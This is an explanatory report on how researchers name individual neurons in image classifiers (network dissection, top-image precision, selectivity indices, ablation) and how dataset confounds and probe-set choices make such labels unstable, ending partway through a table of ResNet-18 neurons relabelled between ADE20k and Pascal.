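# Naming individual neurons in image classifiers, and how dataset confounds mislead

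## How a neuron in an image classifier is given a name

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "minivan" or "hummingbird". Modern classifiers are neural networks, made of layers that each compute a set of numbers from the previous layer's numbers. Each output of a layer is a neuron (many papers say "unit"), and its value for a given image is its activation. Researchers sort images by a neuron's activation and try to describe how the images with high activations differ from those with low ones, using a word or phrase such as "airplane" or "snow". That word or phrase is the neuron label.

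People label neurons because a good test score does not show how a classifier arrives at its answers. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) surveys more than 300 works on the inner parts of neural networks. Its reasons for studying them include finding flaws that test sets miss (such as a bias in the dataset), repairing bugs and determining who is accountable when a system fails. Labels can help with these tasks only if they are correct. A correct label can also help explain a single decision. For example, a network might have classified a picture as a ski resort partly because its snow neuron had a high activation.

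### From pixels to one number per image

Much of the work on naming neurons developed around convolutional networks, which dominated image classification from about 2012 to 2020, before transformers took over. Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025) give a small example in *Image Classification with CNNs*, a Stanford lecture. The picture is 32 × 32 pixels, with three colour values at each pixel. A filter is a block of 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 weights. The network places the filter over one 5 × 5 patch of the picture, multiplies each of the 75 colour values by the weight at the same position, and adds up the products and a constant. The result is a single number, which tends to be large where the patch resembles the pattern in the weights.

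The network then repeats the sum at every position where the filter fits, producing a 28 × 28 grid called the filter's activation map. Six filters give six maps, each of which is one channel. A step called ReLU then sets negative values to zero. The next layer takes all six maps as input, so each of its filters has 5 × 5 × 6 weights and combines the outputs of the six earlier filters. After several such layers, the final layers turn the last maps into class scores.

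Training adjusts the weights in small steps so that the right class scores higher on the training images. A filter can pick up any pattern that helps with this, whether the pattern belongs to the object or to the background. In the first layer, the weights apply directly to colours, so they can be printed as small pictures, which often show edges and colour contrasts. Chen, Covert and Lee (2022) point out in *Neuron interpretation* that this is a special case. In deeper layers, the weights apply to other channels and mean little to a human reader when printed, so researchers mostly study what a deeper neuron responds to.

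The word "neuron" causes some confusion because, as Feucht and Bau (2024) note in *Neuron Interpretation*, some researchers reserve it for one position in a map and call the whole map a channel. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article by Chris Olah and colleagues, writes a neuron as layer[x, y, z], with a place and a channel number, and a channel as layer[:, :, z], with every place included. In the cases that follow, "neuron" in a convolutional layer means the whole channel.

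A whole channel produces a grid of activations for each image, so researchers have to reduce the grid to one number to rank the images. They usually take the mean or the maximum, and the choice can change the ranking. Suppose the grid has 14 × 14 = 196 positions. On one image the channel's activation is 10 at four neighbouring positions and 0 elsewhere, and on another it is 1 everywhere. The maximum ranks the first image higher (10 against 1), while the mean ranks the second higher (1 against about 0.2). Backgrounds and lighting tend to spread over the frame, so the mean gives them more weight than the maximum does.

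Some networks contain the averaging step themselves. In the design that Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, studied, the network averages each map of the last convolutional layer and computes the score of class c as a weighted sum of the averages:

score(c) = w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + … + wₙFₙ

Here F₁ is the average activation of neuron 1 and w₁ is its weight for class c. A neuron with a large positive weight for "bee" raises the bee score whenever its average activation is high, whether a bee or a blurred meadow activated it.

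### Top images, class averages and marked concepts

Naming a neuron requires a probe dataset, a set of images on which to measure the neuron's activations. This can be the network's training set or a different one. ImageNet and Places365 are often used for both training and probing. ImageNet is a database of labelled photographs, best known for a challenge set with 1.3 million training images in 1,000 object classes. Places365 contains photographs of scenes, such as airfields and ski resorts, sorted into 365 categories.

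The quickest method is to run the whole probe dataset through the network, sort the images by activation and look at the top few. If they all show dogs, researchers call the neuron a "dog" neuron. Often the top images don't all show the same thing. Chen and colleagues show sets of the nine image patches with the highest activations for a neuron and add their guesses, including "Text? Dog torsos?" and "Faces or wheels?", both for neurons in the fifth layer of a network. Even when the images agree, the right name can be unclear. Chen and colleagues give the example of baseballs, where real photographs make it hard to tell whether the neuron responds to the shape, the colour or the stitching.

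Another method uses the existing class labels in a dataset like ImageNet. It averages the neuron's activations over all images of each class and ranks the classes from the highest average to the lowest. This list is the neuron's class profile, and the gap between one class and the others is its class selectivity. For any concept, the equivalent score is the mean activation over images that show it minus the mean over images that do not. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) examined 18 measures, including this difference, which failed the paper's checks. One weakness is that the score hardly changes if a random half of the dog labels is missing, because the remaining dog pictures have about the same mean activation as the full set.

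The most laborious common method compares a neuron's activation map with images in which a person or program has marked where each concept appears. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, call this network dissection. They applied it to a network trained to classify scenes from Places365. For each neuron, they set a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 1% of all positions in all images. A separate segmentation program marked 1,825 concepts in the same images, including objects, parts of objects, materials and colours. For every neuron and concept, they then computed the intersection over union (IoU). This is the number of positions where the neuron is above its threshold and the concept is present, divided by the number where at least one of these is true. They labelled each neuron with the concept that had the highest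 IoU.

Bau and colleagues left out matches with an IoU below 4%. In the last convolutional layer, which has 512 neurons, the remaining labels covered 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. The 4% cut-off is low, but even their main example, neuron 150, overlaps with airplanes at an IoU of only 9.0%. The fixed activation threshold partly explains this low score. If airplanes covered 4% of all positions, a neuron active at 1% of all positions could not score above 25%, even if every one of those positions showed an airplane. A test on ImageNet gives more persuasive evidence for the label. A single cut-off on the neuron's peak activation separated the two airplane classes from the other classes with 85.6% balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The network had been trained only on scene classes such as "airfield" and "runway", with no "airplane" class.

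Network dissection uses location, which gives it an advantage over the other two methods. If a neuron responds to the sky around airplanes, the region where it activates should overlap better with areas marked "sky" than with areas marked "airplane", provided that sky is among the marked concepts. Location does not help when a neuron responds to a property of the whole picture, such as soft focus.

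To test whether a match between a neuron and a concept might be a spurious correlation, Bau and colleagues also ablated neurons, setting their output to zero. When they ablated the four neurons that mattered most for "ski resort", which had matched snow, mountains, houses and trees, accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. This is good evidence that the network uses those neurons, but weaker evidence that their names are right. Removing a neuron that responded to any large white surface would presumably lower accuracy by a similar amount, even though "snow" would be a slightly wrong name for it.

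### The general form and three choices inside it

All three methods are versions of one search. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, write the neuron as a function f that turns an image into an activation, and a concept as a function c that turns an image into a number between 0 and 1, the probability that the image shows the concept. The label is then

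label = the c in C that maximizes sim(f, c; D)

where C is a list of candidate concepts, D is the probe dataset and sim is some measure of how well f and c agree on the images in D. Network dissection uses IoU for sim and its 1,825 marked concepts for C. When a person looks at the top images, C is whatever vocabulary comes to mind, and sim is roughly the share of those images that fit the word. *LINE* (2026), a recent labelling method, has the same goal in its formal setup: a function that assigns each neuron in a layer a description from a set of texts.

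The formula looks neutral, but someone has to choose D, C and sim, and each choice can change the name. An example from Oikarinen and colleagues is enough to see it. The probe dataset has six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active on the first three and silent on the rest, so the right name is "pet". Precision is the share of the active images that show the concept, and recall is the share of the images showing the concept on which the neuron is active. (Oikarinen and colleagues attach these two words the other way round, because they treat the concept as a prediction of the neuron.)

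| Candidate label | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Pet" and "animal" tie if sim is precision, and "dog", "cat" and "pet" tie if it is recall. Only IoU picks out the right answer, "pet". But if "pet" is removed from C, IoU picks "dog" with a fairly high score of 0.67, and nothing in the procedure shows that the right word was missing. If "pet" stays in C but the bear, the monkey and the flamingo are removed from D, "pet" and "animal" both score 1 on every measure in the table, because they apply to exactly the same remaining images.

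Of the three choices, D is the easiest to overlook. Yan and colleagues complain that researchers have rarely examined its influence, and they derive bounds on the error from using a limited number of images. Size is only part of the difficulty, because even a large dataset can lack images like the bear in the six-image set, which separated two candidate names.

### A class profile with two readings

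The neuron and numbers below are invented to show how this happens with ordinary photographs. The second column gives the neuron's average activation on each of five classes. The last two columns show whether typical photographs of the class fit each candidate name.

| Class | Average activation | Small wildlife | Close-up with a blurred background |
|---|---|---|---|
| hummingbird | 4.1 | yes | yes |
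| bee | 3.9 | yes | yes |
| daisy | 3.7 | yes | yes |
| ladybird | 3.6 | yes | yes |
| minivan | 0.3 | no | no |

Most people who read the first two columns will name the neuron "small wildlife". The name seems safe because the top four classes are small living things found in a garden or meadow, unlike the minivan, and the gap between 3.6 and 0.3 is wide.

The profile also fits "close-up with a blurred background". To fill the frame with a bee, a photographer has to move in close or use a long lens, and then only a thin slice of the scene is in focus. The background becomes smooth patches of green. The same is true for the ladybird, the daisy and usually the hummingbird. A minivan fills the frame from several metres away, and the street behind it stays fairly sharp.

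The other name fits exactly as well as "small wildlife". The four high classes average 3.8, about 3.5 above the minivan, and this difference is the score of both names because both apply to those four classes and not to the minivan. Any other measure computed from these columns would also score the two names equally. The preference for "small wildlife" comes from the reader, and perhaps from the table's layout, since its rows are labeled with the names of things and readers look for what those things have in common.

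Ten thousand more photographs of the same five classes, taken in the usual way, would not break the tie. Pictures that show one property without the other would help, such as a hummingbird that is small in the frame against a sharply focused hedge, or a wristwatch in close-up on a blurred table. This report later runs that test with numbers on the crosswalk neuron.

### Confounds in the probe images and in the training images

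The blurred background is a confound, a property that occurs with the named concept in the images used and may be what the neuron responds to. Common confounds include backgrounds, objects that often appear beside the named one, and photographic style, which is how a picture was made rather than what it shows. Style includes focus, framing, lighting, a plain backdrop, and whether the image is a photograph or a computer rendering.

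A confound in the probe dataset misleads the person naming the neuron. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) describes a neuron that responds to cartons but may be labelled "cat" because many of its top-activating images show cats in cartons. Similarly, a neuron that responds to spiderwebs can be labelled "spider". The network itself may recognise cartons perfectly well, and testing the neuron on pictures of empty cartons and of cats on sofas would correct the label.

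A confound in the training data affects the network itself. If nearly every bee in the training images has a blurred background, a neuron that responds to blur helps to predict "bee", and training will tend to strengthen its connection to the bee score. Blur is then a spurious feature, one that predicts the class in the training data without being part of the object. A careful researcher might correctly label this neuron "blurred background", but the network would still give a lower bee score to a bee in front of a sharp brick wall and a higher one to a close-up of a coin with a blurred background. Better probe images reveal this problem but cannot fix it.

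The two problems often occur together because researchers commonly probe a network with its own training images or with held-out images from the same source. The images used to name the neuron then contain the same pairing that shaped it, so the neuron looks like a detector of the object. A wrong name alone does not show whether the network has learned a misleading association. The carton neuron is misnamed but may be harmless, while a blur neuron named "small wildlife" also reflects a learned association between blur and small animals that can lead the network to misclassify images.

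Yan and colleagues give a hypothetical medical example. A model predicts pneumonia from chest X-rays and attributes a prediction to a neuron that supposedly represents lung opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, but the neuron actually responds to hospital-specific marks. Their example does not explain how this happened. One possibility is that one hospital treated many of the pneumonia patients and printed its own marks on its X-rays, so the marks predicted the disease during training. If the researchers then named the neuron using X-rays from the same hospitals, cloudy lungs and the marks would have appeared together again. A clinician who trusted the label would mistake a mark for a finding in the patient's chest, and Yan and colleagues warn of harmful treatment decisions. Covering the marks and measuring the activations again could correct the label, but the marks would still make the model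 more likely to predict pneumonia until someone changed the model.

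## AlexNet's lamp unit and the limits of looking at the strongest images

Much of the argument about what a neuron's strongest images prove concerns AlexNet, a convolutional network whose 2012 results on ImageNet helped start the current era of neural networks. It has five convolutional layers, conv1 to conv5, followed by three fully connected layers, in which each neuron produces a single number per image instead of a map. The first two fully connected layers, fc6 and fc7, have 4,096 neurons each, and the last, fc8, has one neuron per class.

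In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) studied a network of this design trained to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of scene. For each neuron, they took the 60 images with the highest activations and cut each one down to the region that activated the neuron. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then described in their own words what the 60 cut-outs had in common and marked the ones that did not fit. The neuron's precision was the share that did fit. About 60% of the neurons in each layer had a precision above 75%, and those among them whose common theme was an object came to be known as object detectors.

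One lamp neuron had a precision of 0.84, meaning that about 50 of its 60 cut-outs showed lamps. The network had been trained only on scene labels such as "bedroom", but Zhou and colleagues counted six lamp neurons among the 256 in the last convolutional stage, each for a different type of lamp, along with 15 for buildings and nine for people. Another 115 did not detect objects.

The precision of 0.84 describes only the top 60 of the roughly 200,000 images that the researchers worked with. It does not measure how many lamps failed to activate the neuron, or what else activated it slightly less strongly than those 60 images. Zhou and colleagues did check some objects further, using 8,220 scene photographs in which people had marked every object, and they reported that many neurons located their objects well. But the 75% rule does not require this check, and a neuron can pass it while missing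 nearly every lamp.

### Other ways to score the same neuron

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared precision with several other measures on the same neurons. The strictest is localist selectivity. A neuron has localist selectivity for a class if every image of that class activates it more strongly than any image of another class. Neuroscientists call a brain cell like this a grandmother cell, after the idea of a cell that responds only to one's grandmother.

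Another measure comes from Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. It uses only averages:

index = (mean for A − mean for the rest) / (mean for A + mean for the rest)

A is the class with the highest average activation. The index is 0 if the neuron's average is the same for all classes and 1 if only images of A activate it. An index of 0.9 means that the average for A is 19 times the average for the rest. In the invented class profile from the previous section, hummingbirds averaged 4.1 and the other four classes together averaged 2.875, so the index is 1.225 / 6.975, or about 0.18. It is this low even though the neuron separates four of the classes very clearly from minivans, because an index built around one class poorly describes a neuron that responds to something several classes share.

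Recall at a fixed precision starts from the strongest image and lowers the threshold for as long as the precision stays at 100% (or, in a milder version, 95%). The score is the share of the class's images that lie above the threshold by then. Maximum informedness drops the demand for high precision. It uses the false-alarm rate, the share of images from all other classes that lie above the threshold:

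informedness = recall − false-alarm rate

The procedure tries every class and every threshold and keeps the highest value.

These scores can differ greatly for one neuron because each class is a tiny part of the dataset. In an invented example, a class has 1,300 of the dataset's 1.3 million images, and 57 of a neuron's 60 strongest images belong to that class. The table shows the scores at the threshold that selects those 60 images and at a much lower one.

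| Threshold | Class images above it | Other images above it | Precision | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| just below the 60 strongest images | 57 | 3 | 95% | 4.4% | 0.0002% |
| lower | 780 | 12,987 | 5.7% | 60% | 1% |

At the high threshold, the neuron looks like an excellent detector, but it misses 1,243 of its 1,300 targets. At the low threshold, it detects most of them with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Because 1% of the 1,298,700 other images is 12,987, about 17 of every 18 images above this threshold show something else. Someone who looks only at the top 60 never sees those images.

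### The monarch butterfly neurons

Gale and colleagues ran an AlexNet trained on ImageNet over about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. They scored 233 neurons in conv5, 2,738 in fc6 and 2,239 in fc7. Each neuron's score was the largest share of its top 60 images that belonged to one class, based on the dataset's labels instead of names given by workers. They did not test the lamp neuron, which belongs to the network trained on scenes, so their results bear only on the method used to name it.

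In fc7, 1,487 of the 2,239 neurons had a class-mean index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. No neuron in any of the three layers was localist. The best recall at perfect precision was only 0.08, for neuron 255 in fc7, although its other scores were high (a precision of 0.97 and an index of 0.90). Its top class was the monarch butterfly, but at least one photograph of something else activated it more strongly than 92% of the monarch photographs did.

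Gale and colleagues examined neuron 1199 in fc6 most closely. Of the 60 images that activated it most, 59 were monarchs, a precision of 0.98, and its index was 0.92. They drew a jitterplot, which places each image as a dot along a horizontal activation axis and shifts the dots randomly up or down so that they don't cover each other. The monarchs' activations ranged from 0 to the maximum of 95, with a mean of 39. Of these monarchs, 72 (5.8%) had an activation of exactly zero, though the example photographs at zero plainly show monarchs. A threshold that selects the top 60 images includes only 59 of the 1,241 monarchs, a recall of about 5%.

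Lowering the threshold creates the opposite problem. At the point of maximum informedness, 0.82 for this neuron, Gale and colleagues report that more than 99% of the images above the threshold were not monarchs. They report the same for neuron 3290, which had the highest informedness of all, 0.91. They call this share a false-alarm rate, which is confusing because the false-alarm rate as they define it, given above, was low. With an informedness of 0.91, it can be at most 9%. Since there are roughly 720,000 images of other classes, 9% is about 65,000 images, compared with at most 1,241 monarchs, so about 98% of the images above the threshold would be something else. The reported figure is slightly higher than these counts allow, but the conclusion is the same. The neuron separates monarchs from other images rather well, yet most of the images above the threshold have no monarch in them.

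The class-mean index could also be misleading. The highest value in any hidden layer was 0.94, for neuron 31 in fc7, but only 11 of that neuron's 100 strongest images came from the class in question. Neuron 0 in the same layer had an index of 0.813 for "maypole" and 0.808 for "chainsaw", but the most common class among its strongest images was "orangutan". Many neurons do not respond to most images, so their average across all other classes can be close to zero, which gives any class with a modest average a high index. A second class with the same average hardly changes the result, since it is only one of the 999 classes in the comparison group. A neuron that responds to only one photograph gets a perfect index of 1 for that photograph's class.

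### Bus neurons and generated lighthouses

AlexNet was already old in 2020, so Gale and colleagues also tested two later networks, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They took neurons that network dissection had labelled "bus" and measured them on 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of which came from three bus classes. In each network they plotted the neuron with the highest IoU for "bus".

| Network and training data | Bus images among the 100 strongest | Mean activation, buses | Mean activation, other images |
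|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0 | 72.5 | 22.8 |
| GoogLeNet, Places365 | 27 | 41.0 | 11.8 |
| VGG-16, Places365 | 53 | 157.6 | 15.2 |

All three respond more to buses than to other images on average, yet none comes close to meeting the 75% rule. The GoogLeNet neuron in the first row has no buses among its 100 strongest images. The highest precision among the 49 "bus" neurons that Gale and colleagues list for the three networks is 0.58. The test is somewhat harsh, because ImageNet gives each photograph one label and a street scene labelled "traffic light" may well contain a bus. That could explain some of the failures, though it seems unlikely to explain a score of zero.

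Researchers can also generate images that activate a neuron strongly, a technique called activation maximization. An earlier group had produced an image for neuron 9 in AlexNet's conv5 that looks like a lighthouse, which suggests that the neuron responds to lighthouses. To find out how often people can interpret such images this way, Gale and colleagues generated 100 images for each of 3,299 neurons and showed them in panels to paid volunteers, who said whether the images had an object, animal or place in common and, if so, named it. An earlier report of the same experiment, *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units* (Gale, Blything and colleagues, 2019), gives the number of volunteers as 333.

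At least 80% of the volunteers saw a common object in 59.3% of the panels for the class neurons in fc8, but in only 4.3% of the panels for conv5 and 3.1% for fc6. Even for these readable panels, the volunteers' word matched the class of the strongest photograph in only 34% of cases in conv5 and 23% in fc6. In conv5, their word never matched the class with the highest class-mean index. For neuron 183 in that layer, the volunteers saw dogs and the strongest photograph was of a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest index was "monitor". The lighthouse picture is therefore unusual, at least for this way of generating images. The other neurons may still be meaningful, because volunteers were told to answer "no" when the images shared only a colour, a shape or a texture, so a neuron for stripes would have counted as unreadable.

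### Evidence without detection

Gale and colleagues conclude that convolutional image classifiers do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers, though they concede that what counts as a "detector" is partly a matter of definition. They suggest that a neuron could reasonably count as one if, at some threshold, it responds to most images of the class and most of the images it responds to belong to the class.

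The strictest measures in the 2019 report set a higher standard than a network needs to meet, as the report's own results show. Neuron 11 in fc8 is AlexNet's output for "goldfinch". AlexNet had classified every goldfinch photograph in the set correctly, so this neuron had the highest of the thousand scores on each one. Its recall at perfect precision was still only 8.4%, almost the same as that of the hidden monarch neuron. Recall at perfect precision rose to 95.2% after softmax, which compares the thousand scores within each image and turns them into probabilities. Raw activations are hard to compare across photographs because an image can produce high scores for many classes at once. Recall at perfect precision on raw activations is therefore a poor test of whether a neuron is useful, since it rejects the goldfinch output as a goldfinch detector.

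The class labels also make some neurons look less selective than they are. ImageNet divides dogs into more than a hundred breeds, so a neuron that responded perfectly to dogs would have its 60 strongest images spread over many classes and would get a low precision. The workers who judged the lamp neuron could choose their own labels, such as "dog" or "lamp". Narrow classes could account for only a small part of the monarch neurons' tens of thousands of wrong images, because ImageNet has five other butterfly classes with at most 1,300 training photographs each.

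A neuron with a precision of 5.7% can also be useful. In the invented example, the chance that an image belongs to the class is 1 in 1,000 for a random image and about 1 in 18 for an image that puts the neuron above its lower threshold. Suppose a second neuron has the same recall and false-alarm rate, and its errors are independent of the first one's. Both would be above their thresholds for 468 images of the class and about 130 others, so the precision of the pair would be 78%. Later layers combine thousands of such signals. But the gain depends on the errors being independent. If both neurons responded to the blurred background behind the butterfly, they would make the same mistakes, and the second would add almost nothing.

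Neuron 1199's activation was zero for about 83% of all images but for only 5.8% of the monarchs, so a nonzero activation is evidence that an image shows a monarch. Gale and colleagues say only that the neuron responds to unknown features that are more common in monarchs than in other images. Those features might be orange and black patches, or something about how people photograph butterflies. We can't tell which from the 59 monarchs among the 60 images that activated the neuron most, because nearly all of them show both.

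### Do selective neurons matter to the network?

Morcos and colleagues tested whether selective neurons matter more to a network's performance than others. They used a small network trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. They ablated neurons one at a time and measured how the damage correlated with each neuron's class-mean index. If selective neurons mattered more, the correlation would be clearly positive. It was 0.095 on MNIST and −0.428 on CIFAR-10, where ablating selective neurons tended to do less damage. Most of the negative correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. They warned that studying networks through their most selective neurons "may be misleading".

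The flaws of the index could explain the results, as the 2019 report by Gale and colleagues suggests. But Morcos and colleagues found similar results when they repeated the analysis with mutual information, which also gives credit to neurons that carry information about many classes. They noted that they had measured selectivity for classes, not for features such as wheels or fur.

More seriously, overall accuracy hides damage to individual classes. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed a bed-detecting neuron from an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy went from 50.6% to 50.4%, while accuracy on "youth hostel" fell by 23% and on "bedroom" by 15%. Averaged over 365 classes, those two losses lower overall accuracy by only about 0.1 percentage points. For more than half the neurons in conv5, removing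 the neuron lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10%. Removing a more class-selective neuron tended to cause a larger loss in the worst-affected class.

The same experiments included a neuron in an ImageNet network that responds to trade signs on a white background. Removing it hurt performance on "ambulance", "tow truck" and "pop bottle", which shows that the network relies on the neuron for these classes. The effect on "pop bottle" shows that "vehicles" would be the wrong name for the neuron, although the first two classes alone might suggest it.

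Ablation has a limitation of its own, which Leavitt and Morcos (2021), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, set out to avoid. If several neurons carry the same information, removing one does little harm even when the information is essential. Removal also can't show whether the network needed to develop selective neurons in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed the training, which normally minimises the classification error alone:

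loss = classification error − α × (average class-mean index of the hidden neurons)

Training penalises selectivity when α is negative and rewards it when α is positive. In ResNet18, an 18-layer network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, setting α to −1 lowered the average selectivity index from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. Accuracy was still no worse than normal at an index of 0.12 and dropped only below about 0.10. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy even at the smallest positive α tested. On CIFAR-10, a 20-layer network lost only about 2% of accuracy when its average index fell by a factor of 20, nearly to zero.

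The network might have kept its selectivity under the penalty by moving it from single neurons into weighted combinations of them. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations and found that these had become less selective too. So a network can classify images well with very little class selectivity in its hidden neurons. But this does not show that a network trained without the penalty makes no use of its bed neuron. The penalty also does not apply directly to a neuron for wheels, which may respond to dozens of classes and so already have a low selectivity index.

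If class selectivity is mostly unnecessary, its appearance in ordinary training needs explaining. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, tracked ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, as it trained on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the data, then fell again in the early and middle layers. Penalising it from the start reduced the final accuracy, but penalising it only from the fifth pass onwards made little difference. They suggest that the selective neurons in the early and middle layers are left over from a crude early solution. In the last group of layers, however, selectivity stayed high, and throughout training, removing selective neurons did more damage than removing random ones.

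Part of the disagreement may also come from sorting neurons by selectivity alone. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) divided the neurons of each layer into 16 equal groups by their selectivity for a class and their average activation, then removed one group at a time. In all four networks they tested, including AlexNet, removing the group that was both most selective and most active had the largest effect. Removing it from AlexNet's third convolutional layer lowered the correct answer for pictures of bookcases by nearly 300 places in the network's ranking of the thousand classes. Removing other selective groups had little effect, although a simple classifier trained on their activations could recognise the class.

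## The ResNet-18 neuron labelled pool table on one dataset and horse on another

When a group at Princeton University applied network dissection twice to the same scene classifier, one neuron was labelled "pool table" on one set of images and "horse" on another. This happened even though network dissection takes location into account, which ought to make its labels harder to confound than labels based on whole photographs.

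The 2020 study of airplane and snow neurons used a computer program to outline the concepts. The Princeton group used outlines drawn by people, as *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) did when it introduced the method.

### From outlined pictures to a label

The images come from Broden, the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset, which Bau and colleagues assembled from several older collections. These include ADE20k, which consists of scenes such as rooms and streets, and Pascal, which has many photographs of animals and vehicles. Others supply materials and textures. Most concepts have pixel-accurate outlines, but scene and texture names apply to the whole image. Bau and colleagues merged synonyms, dropped concepts with fewer than ten images and added colour names, which left 1,197 concepts to test. A pixel can belong to several concepts, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts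 as "cat", "leg" and "black".

Labelling one neuron takes six steps:

1. Run every image through the network and store the neuron's activation map.
2. Collect the activations from all positions in all maps and find the threshold that only 0.5% of them exceed.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the outlines. A map in AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 13 × 13 values, so bilinear interpolation fills the gaps with weighted averages of the nearest values.
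4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches the threshold as active.
5. For each concept, add up pixels over the whole dataset and compute the IoU between the active pixels and the outlined ones.
6. Give the neuron the concept with the highest IoU if that IoU is above 0.04. Otherwise leave the neuron without a label.

The sums in step 5 include only images in which someone marked at least one concept of the same category. A texture such as "striped" is therefore scored on the texture photographs, while "crosswalk" is scored on street scenes. This may explain one disagreement that Bau and colleagues report. For a neuron in the fourth layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, the method produced the label "crosswalk", but a person looking at the neuron's top images had written "horizontal lines". When the neuron responds to white stripes on a road, its score for "crosswalk" rises but its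 score for textures does not, because nobody marked textures in the street photographs.

Bau and colleagues warn that a neuron will score badly if its concept is missing from Broden. It can also score well for a different concept, as the neuron in the six-image example did for "dog" when "pet" was missing from the list.

"Network Dissection" reports that moving the 0.04 cut-off changes how many neurons get labels but hardly changes how networks rank by number of labelled neurons. That is reassuring when comparing networks, but it doesn't help much with a single neuron whose best score is 0.042, just above the cut-off.

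The fixed threshold, which helped to keep the airplane neuron's IoU low, can also rule out a name altogether, and this matters for the pool-table neuron. Because the neuron is active on 0.5% of all pixels, a concept that covers less than about 0.02% of all pixels can't reach an IoU of 0.04, even if the neuron is active on every pixel of the concept. A concept that covers more than 12.5%, as "wall" or "sky" might, can't reach it either. Whether a neuron can get a given name therefore depends partly on how much of the probe dataset the concept fills.

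### Evidence for the labels

Bau and colleagues asked paid workers whether each label described most of 15 image patches that activated the neuron strongly. In AlexNet's fifth layer, the workers accepted 71% of the method's labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Bau and colleagues counted only neurons for which workers had already agreed with the human label. The workers again saw only strong activations, so this test shares the weakness of the lamp neuron's precision.

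Bau and colleagues also tested whether single neurons are worth labelling. They replaced the 256 neurons of the fifth layer with 256 random mixtures of them, using a rotation that loses no information, so a network that undoes the rotation classifies exactly as before. But the number of distinct concepts matched fell by 80%. If the labels were accidents of searching through 1,197 words, the mixtures should have matched about as many concepts as the neurons did. Neurons evidently line up with something that people outline in pictures. The experiment can't confirm any particular label, since a neuron for horizontal lines would also overlap with crosswalks better than a random mixture does.

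Ablation adds evidence that the network uses the labelled neurons. In course notes on the 2020 study, Feucht and Bau report that removing only the neuron labelled "snow" lowered accuracy on "ski resort" by 9–10%. If those are percentage points, the drop is more than half of the 17.4 points that the scene classifier lost when Bau's group removed four neurons together. Neither drop shows that the neurons' labels are correct.

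### 123 neurons on ADE20k and Pascal

Another way to test a label is to repeat the labelling on other images. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) did this with a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. Using code from the method's developers, they ran network dissection separately on two parts of Broden, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images). Only the photographs and their outlines differed between the two runs.

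In the last layer before the class scores, 123 of the 512 neurons passed the 0.04 cut-off on both ADE20k and Pascal. Of these, 24 got the same label on both datasets, including neuron 463, which was labelled "snow". Others changed to a near-synonym. Neuron 386 went from "autobus" on ADE20k to "bus" on Pascal, and neuron 9 from "plant" to "potted plant". But neuron 239 went from "pool table" to "horse", neuron 257 from "tent" to "bus" and neuron 384 from "washer" to "bicycle".

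*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2023) gives two different counts of the neurons that changed meaning. The main text reports 60 of 123, as does the main text of the 2022 preprint, but the supplement reports 69 of 123 and lists the neurons. The preprint's complete list also contains 69 rows. Slides by Ramaswamy and colleagues for the same paper give 56%, which fits 69 (56.1%) and not 60 (48.8%).

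None of these documents explains the difference. A slip is plausible, because the passage that gives 60 also gives an average similarity of 0.078 where the accompanying table has 0.087, apparently with two digits swapped. The group may instead have drawn the line between "similar" and "very different" differently for each count. The list of 69 treats "car" and "bus" as very different, and also "sea" and "boat", but counts "runway" and "airplane" as similar, along with "person" and "hair". Reclassifying nine such pairs as similar would turn 69 into 60. The figure of 69 is better supported because anyone can check it against the list. By either count, about half of the neurons labelled on both datasets got labels with very different meanings.

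The method labelled seven neurons "pool table" on ADE20k, but gave the same neurons seven different names on Pascal.

| Neuron | IoU for "pool table" on ADE20k | IoU for "pool table" on Pascal | Label on Pascal | IoU of that label on Pascal | IoU of that label on ADE20k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 446 | 0.193 | 0.006 | TV monitor | 0.086 | 0.0 |
| 47 | 0.135 | 0.002 | airplane | 0.079 | 0.0 |
| 413 | 0.090 | 0.003 | motorbike | 0.070 | 0.0 |
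| 239 | 0.069 | 0.0 | horse | 0.171 | 0.011 |
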